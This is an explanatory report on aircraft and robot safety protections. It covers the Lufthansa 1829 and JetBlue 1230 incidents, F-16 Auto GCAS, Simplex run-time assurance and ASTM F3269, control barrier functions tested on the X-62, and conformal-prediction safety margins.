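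The trigger for the fault in the air-data unit remains unknown. The investigators thought a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference were each unlikely. They did not have enough evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck one of the unit's chips. The same possibility came up after the JetBlue incident 17 years later.

### Lufthansa 1829 and the outvoted sensor

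On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain. Eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. From then on, the computers used an angle of about 4.5 degrees, regardless of the aircraft's actual angle.

At first this made no difference, because 4.5 degrees was below the limit. But as the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the limit, AlphaProt, fell. The commander noticed that the band marking the protected range on the speed display was rising unusually fast. To a pilot, this looks like the aircraft is getting too slow, so the co-pilot sensibly reduced the rate of climb to gain speed. The extra speed raised the Mach number, which lowered the limit further.

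When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the frozen reading, so the protection activated at once and lowered the nose. Leaving the autopilot on would probably only have delayed this. According to the BFU, the autopilot disconnects by itself when the measured angle exceeds AlphaProt by one degree, which would have happened once AlphaProt fell to 3.5 degrees.

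The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

Full back stick worked because AlphaMax, which was 5.8 degrees when the autopilot came off, was still higher than the sensors' frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. A full pull therefore demanded a larger angle than the one reported, and the computers raised the nose. But AlphaMax falls as the Mach number rises, and an aircraft in a dive gains speed. If AlphaMax had dropped below 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would have demanded a smaller angle than the one reported, and the computers would have kept lowering the nose. A month later, Airbus warned airlines that full back stick might not stop the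 descent in such a case.

The third sensor was working throughout, but the voting system rejected it. The A321's computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject an air-data unit whose reading is too far from it. If both frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 1 degree from each frozen sensor's reading and 2 degrees from the correct one. When two sensors agree, the average is always closer to their reading than to the third, so the third crosses the threshold first, whether or not it is right.

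The computers rejected the third unit about a minute after the descent began. Even before that, they had not used its reading to calculate the limits. As long as the computers accept units 1 and 2, they use only those two and keep the third for comparison.

Voting offers little defence against a common-cause failure like this one. An examination of all three sensors at their manufacturer, attended by BFU, found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Two sensors had frozen together before. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that in 2008, water froze inside two angle-of-attack sensors of an A320 near Perpignan, France, three days after entering during a rinsing. In that case the frozen sensors had the opposite effect, and the stall protection did not activate when the crew slowed the aircraft to check it. The crash killed all seven people on board.

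The Lufthansa commander now had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The protection also limited how far the stabiliser could trim the nose up, so the crew could not use trim to relieve the force on the stick. They searched their emergency handbook but found no procedure that fitted the situation. They reset two of the flight computers, one after the other, but this did not help.

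They then exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. At 08:36, on the technicians' suggestion, they switched off air-data unit 3, which belonged to the one working sensor. Nothing changed, and they switched it back on. At 08:52, after reviewing the readings of all three sensors, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

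The crew did so at 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent began. The aircraft switched to alternate law, the commander could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* explains that switching off one unit was enough because the computers had already rejected unit 3. Two of the three units were now out of use. The aircraft landed safely at its destination.

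In December 2014, Airbus and EASA, the European aviation regulator, gave all A320-family crews an emergency procedure for this fault, which is to switch off two of the three air-data units. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then ordered airlines to replace angle-of-attack sensors.

### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from the crew while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The autopilot stayed on, and according to BEA's short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, it corrected the pitch-down after four to five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one elevator aileron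 computer (ELAC) to another. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second of the A320's two ELACs as faulty.

The NTSB, which leads the investigation, has not named a cause. Its preliminary text, reproduced by the independent research site NTSB Reports (2025), describes the event and lists the parts sent for examination. It also cites a preliminary assessment by Airbus that identified a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. In late August 2026, the NTSB's record still listed the investigation as ongoing, with no final report.

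The explanation involving the sun comes from Airbus, which announced on 28 November 2025 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airbus told airlines that the computers were vulnerable to this when they ran software version L104.

EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The directives refer only to a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor and do not adopt the solar explanation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European directive in July 2026, uses the same wording. The regulators acted because a larger elevator movement could, in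 the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure, which the load limit in normal law is meant to prevent.

Airlines fixed most aircraft quickly by going back to the previous software version, L103+. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the work takes three hours per aircraft and that about 550 US aircraft might need it. Worldwide, the number was around 6,000, and by 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work. JetBlue had more trouble than other US airlines. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that 50 of its 150 affected aircraft were still grounded on the Sunday after the directives. EASA now also accepts later versions of the computer.

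Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how changing software might protect a computer from radiation. Aircraft systems cope with flipped bits mainly by having several channels make the same calculation, so that the others outvote a corrupted one. Software can add a further defence. In the Airbus A380 landing gear system that Daniels worked on, the software kept three copies of all critical data and, if a particle corrupted one, restored it from the others.

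Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that lacked such defences and that the other channels did not cross-check. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, considered a similar possibility, that the new version takes some action under a condition that corrupted data can trigger. He also thought the hardware might differ between the versions, and remained puzzled. The return to L103+ will not show whether Airbus has found the right cause, because uncommanded pitch-downs are so rare that several years without one would be likely either way.

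FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the new software as an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Investigators have not established that this new function, or any envelope protection, commanded the JetBlue pitch-down. If Airbus is right, though, the update also made the aircraft more vulnerable to a different danger.

### How a crew can remove the protection

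Airbus pilots have no single switch to turn off the stall protection, so they have to switch off air-data units until the computers have too few for normal law. The Lufthansa crew needed almost an hour and help from the ground to discover this. Crews now have a written procedure for the same fault.

The procedure still depends on the pilots recognising that the protection is wrong and the aircraft is flying normally, even though a display suggests they are too slow. Following it leaves them without stall protection for the rest of the flight, and if they are mistaken, they switch that protection off when the aircraft is about to stall.

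A soft limit would probably have served the Lufthansa pilots better. They could have overpowered the false command immediately, before understanding it, and pulling the stick fully back would have worked at any Mach number. They would still have had to keep pulling until someone found the cause. They also had time, because the fault appears only as the Mach number rises, which usually happens at high altitude, where an aircraft can lose 4,000 feet without hitting the ground.

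A soft limit would have made little difference on the Qantas flight. The captain reacted at once, but the first command lasted less than two seconds, and people were already hitting the ceiling before any pilot could have overpowered it. Neither kind of override helps much against an error that brief. A filter that stopped the second spike would have protected the passengers, as would fastened seat belts.

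## The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance and the aviation standard that followed

The American F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) waits until a crash is almost unavoidable, then flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. It almost never acts, unlike Airbus's protections, which act whenever a pilot commands more than the limits allow. Auto GCAS checks a human pilot, but NASA engineers later used the same design to check software that is too complex to certify. Their work led to an aviation standard for run-time assurance.

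### Crashes that a warning could not prevent

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot did not notice the danger or could not avoid it. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Some pilots concentrate too long on a target, and others lose their sense of which way is up. A hard turn can also drain blood from the brain until the pilot faints. The average blackout lasts 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

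Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn at more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor radioed for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and that a disoriented one may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre. Human override does not help either, because it depends on the same impaired pilot.

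The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the programme, partly because of flawed accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. His own analysis showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and the system entered service in 2014.

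### From predicted path to 5-g pull

Auto GCAS works out the aircraft's position and altitude from satellite navigation and other sensors, and compares them with an onboard terrain map. It also predicts the escape path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of NASA slides by Hook and Skoog, shows that the prediction accounts for how well the aircraft can manoeuvre and how uncertain the estimates are.

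As long as the escape path clears the ground, the pilot can keep flying. On the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, two arrowheads move towards each other as the danger grows. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Edwards AFB, the California base that tested the system. It rolls the aircraft abruptly upright, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time or switch it off.

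The F-16 therefore sets its own lowest safe altitude, recalculating it throughout the flight by an approved method. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* contrasts this with the F-22, whose pilot chooses a fixed minimum altitude.

A simple calculation shows why a fixed floor is a poor fit for low flying. If we ignore the time taken to roll upright, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive at 5 g is roughly

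height lost = v²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)

where v is its speed, γ the angle of the dive and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 600 miles per hour, it loses about 90 feet from a 10-degree dive and about 1,760 feet from a 45-degree dive. A floor high enough for the steep dive would block a great deal of safe low flying, and one low enough for the shallow dive would not save a pilot in the steep one.

The moving limit needs more information than the fixed one. An error in the aircraft's position can make the system locate a hill incorrectly, which might cause a needless recovery or prevent a necessary one. Hook and Skoog's diagram therefore places integrity checks before the command to manoeuvre. Auto GCAS has much more authority than MCAS had, since it can roll the aircraft and pull 5 g, but it uses this authority only until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

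### Why preventing collisions comes third

Airman Magazine lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, dogfight and fly in close formation without the system getting in the way.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

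*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) ranks recovering the aircraft last, below preventing nuisance warnings, because a pilot who finds the system annoying can switch it off. The system's designers expected it to prevent up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in past accident records. If nuisance activations led pilots to switch it off on half their flights, it would prevent only about 49 percent. A version that prevented 90 percent and stayed on would save far more people.

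The designers measured what counted as a nuisance by having test pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the pilot's comfort limit and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

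Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, give 1.5 seconds as the limit for all the errors and delays in the system, because acting earlier would annoy the pilot and the aircraft might not clear the ground if the system acted later. An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour covers about 1,300 feet in that time. Older systems used height above the ground to judge whether acting would annoy the pilot, which is a worse measure because the same height can be comfortable in level flight and fatal in a dive.

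Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that the manoeuvre matched their training and that the arrowheads let them anticipate it. These pilots had experience of the system's development and thought highly of its engineers, so ordinary squadron pilots might have been harder to convince.

Some decision makers also needed convincing. Koltai and colleagues came across the saying that such crashes "weed out the weak", meaning that good pilots do not fly into the ground and so do not need the system. Combat equipment tended to get funding before safety equipment, so the programme's supporters promoted Auto GCAS as both.

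Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them, and that the arrowheads could help them judge how close to the ground they can go. This is the moral hazard that Morris and colleagues discussed for autonomous machines. The order of the rules does little to prevent it, because a system that does not interfere with pilots is also easier to rely on.

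### Counting the saves

The latest dated official count is from 2022, when the US Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. An earlier announcement by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) listed 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. Two undated pages give other totals since 2014. Lockheed Martin's page lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

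Airman Magazine reported an Air Force forecast, based on past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. The system had saved more than 10 by July 2020.

Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without Auto GCAS, and the Air Force and Lockheed Martin disagree about two of the three F-22 cases. Both count the third as a save. In Alaska in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled past the vertical and was diving at about 600 miles per hour when Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. It finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

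In 2016, an F-22 pilot descending over the Gulf of Mexico heard an alert and recovered without the automatic manoeuvre. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent and would probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. In 2021, the system took over from an F-22 pilot who had lost sight of another aircraft and was diving towards the Pacific. Lockheed Martin, citing a Defense Department review, counts neither incident as a save. It also said it could not do its usual analysis of the F-22 cases because only limited data from that aircraft's fixed-floor software was available.

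Even the lower totals are good evidence that the system works, especially since several of the pilots could not have saved themselves. The US Navy has been slower to adopt it. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy told Congress that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

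### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS lets a pilot do almost anything because it can perform a simple manoeuvre if the pilot fails. Computer scientists developed a similar arrangement for software. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who named it the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

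A Simplex system pairs a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify with one that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to show that it is safe. The complicated controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that it is about to go wrong, and then the simple one takes over. Engineers have to prove that the monitor switches early enough for the simple controller to succeed, but not that the complicated controller always behaves well.

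Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof checker to establish what a proof of the system's safety requires. The system must start in a safe state and stay safe while the complicated controller is running under the monitor. Any handover must happen in a state from which the simple controller will keep the system safe.

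One of their examples is a drone that follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Suppose the drones must stay 50 metres apart, the follower can be at most 10 metres per second faster than the leader, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The follower closes the distance by up to 25 metres while braking. If the monitor checks once a second, the follower could close a further 10 metres before the monitor detects it, so the monitor has to switch to braking at 85 metres. If it checks every three seconds, it has to switch at 105 metres. The safety margin therefore depends partly on how often the monitor checks.

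The proof treats the complicated controller as a black box, so it works even for a neural network that nobody fully understands. But it assumes that both drones stay within certain speed limits. If the network could make the follower exceed its limit, the proof would no longer apply, so something also has to enforce that limit.

### NASA's route from fighters to a standard

After finishing the fighter research, NASA's engineers restructured the ground-collision software between 2012 and 2017 to suit other types of aircraft. They worked with the FAA to adapt it for private aeroplanes and small drones. Mark Skoog of NASA worked on both the F-16 programme and this later project.

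A drone flying without a pilot must avoid hazards besides the ground, so from 2015 the team added monitors that kept it within permitted airspace and chose a place for a forced landing. The monitors' commands can conflict, for example when avoiding a hillside would take the drone into forbidden airspace. Hook and Skoog describe a component they call a "moral compass", which compares the consequences and chooses the action that avoids the worst one. It puts human life ahead of the aircraft and, when necessary, safety ahead of the mission.

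According to the slides, the FAA learned of this work and saw in it a way to certify autonomous aircraft. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, set up a working group to turn the concept into a standard, F3269, and published the first edition in 2017. The research on Simplex and run-time assurance also contributed. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, give much of the credit to studies of adaptive flight control for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

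### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides a run-time assurance system into five parts. The table compares them with their rough equivalents in Auto GCAS.

| Part | Job | Equivalent in Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work but lacks the usual evidence of safety | The pilot's flying |
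| Input manager | Checks data before the other safety parts use it | Integrity checks on the aircraft's data |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and decides what should be in control | Comparison of the escape path with the terrain |
| Switch | Passes one source of commands to the aircraft | Handover to the autopilot |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Roll upright and 5-g pull |

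Every part except the complex function must meet the standard of evidence set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the job would normally require the highest level of assurance, the parts that supervise the complex function must meet that level. The manufacturer must still do rigorous verification, but on simpler components. It can also update the complex function after certification without repeating as much of the approval process.

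The designer must also show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and a recovery function can respond to it, at every speed, altitude or other condition in which the complex function operates. A recovery that works at 100 miles per hour, for example, may not work at 200. If either the monitor or the recovery function is missing for some conditions, the designer must add it or forbid operation in those conditions.

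The input manager addresses the weakness behind the MAX crashes. One of its methods checks whether separately measured quantities are consistent with a known model of how the aircraft behaves. An angle-of-attack reading of 74.5 degrees during an ordinary climb would be an obvious mismatch. This check can sometimes catch a false reading even when several sensors agree, as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight did, but only if the model is accurate enough to reveal the error.

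ASTM allows safety limits to be fixed or to change in flight, but says that designers must determine them during design. The same rule applies to the trigger thresholds that the monitor derives from those limits. An aircraft may therefore calculate its minimum altitude from terrain and speed using a formula that people chose, as the F-16 does. A monitor that learned new thresholds in service would not fit this definition.

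A person can also serve as the recovery function. The standard gives the example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it misbehaves, an automatic recovery function takes over, and if that fails too, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. The MAX crashes give reason to doubt that last step unless the pilot has been flying recently and has time to respond. The 2017 edition did require designers to include human response time when calculating how early a recovery must begin.

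The 2017 edition also carried over the main lesson of Auto GCAS by telling manufacturers to minimise nuisance activations because they undermine confidence in the system. It also told them to treat repeated recoveries on one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is faulty. If the monitor returns control to the complex function as soon as the aircraft is barely safe, that function may immediately cause another intervention, and control can switch rapidly between the two. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it.

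### Rules for learned components

F3269 offers a way to contain a learned component without certifying it by the usual methods. When ASTM wrote the second edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components. Aviation authorities have since begun to address these components directly.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue learning in use. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a more formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, were still drafting a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning.

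Freezing a model makes the problem easier because engineers test the same version that flies. A frozen model can still behave badly in conditions outside its training data, so it may need a run-time monitor. The need is greater for a component that continues learning, because its behaviour can change after the tests.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Simplex switches control at a threshold. A control barrier function instead restricts how fast a machine may approach its limit. Let h be the distance left before the limit, such as an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude. The usual condition is

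dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than a times its present size. The closer the aircraft is to the floor, the more slowly it may descend, and at the floor it may not descend at all.

Suppose the floor is at 1,000 feet. The table shows the fastest descent allowed for two values of a.

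| Altitude | Margin h | a = 0.1 per second | a = 0.2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 200 ft/s | 400 ft/s |
| 1,500 ft | 500 ft | 50 ft/s | 100 ft/s |
| 1,000 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft/s | 0 ft/s |

If a pilot always descends as fast as the condition allows, the margin shrinks exponentially, so in theory the aircraft never reaches the floor. From 3,000 feet, it reaches 1,500 feet after about 14 seconds with the smaller a and about 7 seconds with the larger one.

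In practice, there is a limit to how large a can be. To keep obeying the condition, the aircraft has to slow its descent at a rate of a²h. At 2,000 feet, that is 20 feet per second squared when a is 0.1, for a total of about 1.6 g including the 1 g of level flight. The total rises to about 3.5 g when a is 0.2 and 6.6 g when a is 0.3, which is more than Auto GCAS uses in a recovery. A large a can therefore allow a descent that the aircraft cannot stop in time. A small a leaves plenty of room to stop but restricts the pilot when there is no danger.

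Whoever chooses the value of *a* therefore decides how much safety margin the aircraft keeps at each speed, even if someone else set the 1,000-foot floor. A learning program that could adjust *a* could reduce the margin without changing the floor, and a regulator who checked only the floor would miss the reduction.

### The Guardrails flights

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report tests of Guardrails, a system based on this theory, aboard the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight. As far as they know, it was the first controller based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails supervised a human pilot on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024.

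Guardrails does not enforce the condition above directly, because the necessary calculations become too heavy for a detailed aircraft model. Instead, it repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest margin along that path and uses it to decide how much control the pilot should keep. The command it sends to the aircraft is

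command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command)

with λ = e^(−βh), where h is now the smallest predicted margin and β is a number that the designers choose. Far from the limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control.

Suppose β is 0.002 per foot, the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g. With a predicted margin of 2,000 feet, λ is about 0.02 and the aircraft follows the pilot's command almost exactly. At 500 feet, λ is 0.37 and the combined command is about 0.87 g. At 100 feet, λ is 0.82 and the combined command is 1.32 g, enough to raise the nose. The combined command reaches 1 g at a margin of about 350 feet, so a pilot who kept pushing gently would tend to stay around that height above the floor. β has much the same role here as a, in that a larger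 β lets the pilot get closer before Guardrails takes much control.

The researchers tested three kinds of limit, separately and in combination: a load on the aircraft and pilot of between 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude of between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The pilot tried to break the limits. All 14 test points met the researchers' success criteria, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and did not cross the boundary.

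The load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The researchers had enforced these limits only by capping the command, assuming the aircraft would follow it smoothly with a short delay. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way and overshot. A slightly tighter cap would probably have prevented this. The overshoots were harmless, but they show that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model and only approximately to the aircraft. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

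Guardrails felt different to the pilot at different limits. When the pilot pushed towards the floor or ceiling, it took control gradually and always left the pilot some. Near the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because the pilot's push and the system's response alternately overpowered each other. The researchers could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. When the pilot steered away from the limit, the pilot quickly regained control.

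The pilot had much less influence at the map boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and then, for about 25 seconds, countered the pilot's attempts to roll towards it, with λ close to 1. In a later test it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to stay clear. The pilot could still disengage the system, and did so to end one test. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails was not controlling speed, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

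Auto GCAS would have let the pilot fly normally until the last moment and then intervened abruptly. Guardrails intervenes earlier and more gently, so the aircraft can fly along a limit for a long time. But the researchers found that it activated further from the floor than they wanted. A fighter pilot flying low over hills might find this a nuisance, which the F-16's designers had carefully avoided by keeping their system from intervening until the last 1.5 seconds.

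There is also much less evidence for Guardrails. If the 14 tests were independent random trials, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The same calculation for the 1,670 Auto GCAS recoveries gives an upper limit of less than 0.2 percent. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which sells this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be valuable. Guardrails is meant to supervise AI pilots as well as human ones. VISTA can fly under AI control, but a person flew it in all of these tests.

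## Experiments with safety limits that adjust from data

The F-16's lowest safe altitude changes throughout a flight according to a formula that engineers wrote. Researchers are now testing margins and thresholds that programs derive from data instead. Some programs learn a threshold before use and then leave it fixed. Others keep adjusting it in service, which ASTM's standard does not allow for. Most of these experiments ran in simulation, and most used a statistical method called conformal prediction.

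### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how much margin to leave. Suppose a program predicts how far a delivery robot will roll before it stops, and engineers measure how far the robot overshoots the prediction on 19 test stops. If the next stop is like the others, each of the 20 overshoots is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the test overshoots. If the robot leaves a margin equal to the largest test overshoot, it will have too little room on about 5 percent of stops.

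In general, with N recorded errors and an acceptable miss rate ε, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 recorded errors and an acceptable miss rate of 10 percent, k is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. The calculation appeals to people who work with neural networks because it does not depend on how the program makes its predictions.

The 5 percent overshoot rate depends on the new stop resembling the recorded ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the next stop could just as well have come anywhere in the record. If every test took place on a dry floor and the floor is now wet, the rate no longer applies. It is also an average over all stops, so a robot could keep to it overall while overshooting on most slopes.

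The number of recorded errors also limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. With 19 errors, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 5 percent, and a rate of one in a million would require 999,999 errors.

### Warning a test pilot

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres before anyone knows exactly how the aircraft will behave, and they have to decide when to abort. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor meant to warn pilots at least a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe. The monitor learns when to give the warning from simulated flights.

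In each run, the simulated pilot commanded the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Members of the US Air Force's test pilot school supplied the flight model, and the researchers varied its parameters at random between runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and kept simulating until they had 50 unsafe runs.

The monitor uses the last three sets of readings to predict the aircraft's motion a quarter of a second ahead. It then checks whether the prediction is closer to an example from an unsafe run or to one from a safe run. Conformal prediction sets the warning threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of the runs that become unsafe.

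The researchers trained the monitor on 10 datasets, tested it on 500 runs, and plotted the results over a range of chosen miss rates. The monitor kept its actual miss rate below the chosen one and raised fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives, including one that used only the current sideways acceleration.

The method that learned from examples did not beat a rule based on the *predicted* sideways acceleration. Feldman and colleagues point out that such a rule is possible only when engineers can say exactly what makes a flight unsafe. That is a fair point, but engineers could specify the danger in this case, and learning it from examples brought no advantage.

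The guaranteed miss rate assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the range of simulated ones. Flight tests are done partly because the real aircraft may differ from the model, and the monitor would be most useful when it does, but that is also when this assumption is least secure. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, and because no pilots took part, the test does not show whether they could have used the warning.

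### Smaller safety zones around factory robots

Another experiment with a threshold that stays fixed in use produced a much larger gain. Current methods for keeping a robot from hitting a person may assume that the person can move at 2 metres per second in any direction, which forces the robot to stop or slow down for movements that people rarely make. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict from camera images where a person's joints will be, and used conformal prediction to draw a sphere around each predicted position. The resulting zones were 7.6 times smaller in volume than those based on the worst-case assumption.

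The researchers put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, the reliability grade that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. They call the result necessary but not sufficient for that grade.

The figure applies to a test distribution in which a person spends 2.3 minutes of every hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, five minutes an hour would push it above the ceiling. The guarantee also requires new movements to resemble the recorded ones, so a separate detector checks for unfamiliar poses. When it detects one, the system reverts to its earlier prediction of where the person would be.

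### An allowance that moves after every outcome

A margin learned in advance can become wrong when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction. Their method keeps a running allowance, which is the share of errors that may exceed the margin, and changes it after every prediction:

new allowance = old allowance + γ(target − miss)

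Here "miss" is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss is not necessarily an accident. The designer chooses the step size γ, and a higher allowance means a thinner margin.

With a target miss rate of 10 percent and a step size of 0.05, the method raises the allowance by 0.005 after each step without a miss and cuts it by 0.045 after each miss. One miss therefore cancels nine steps without a miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

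Suppose 10 percent of a robot's recorded errors exceed 40 centimetres and half exceed 10 centimetres. If that record stays the same, a quiet spell has the following effect.

| Quiet steps in a row | Allowance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 cm |
| 80 | 50% | 10 cm |
| 180 | 100% | None |

At ten steps a second, the margin is gone after 18 seconds. Twenty misses in a row then bring the allowance back to 10 percent. Over the 200 steps, the robot misses exactly 10 percent of the time, as intended, but all the misses come in the last 20 steps.

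Such a long period without misses is unlikely while conditions match the recorded data, because a smaller margin soon produces misses that widen it again. It can happen when conditions become easier than the recorded ones, for example when a robot moves from rough ground to a smooth floor. The margin shrinks to suit the floor, leaving the robot with very little margin when it returns to rough ground.

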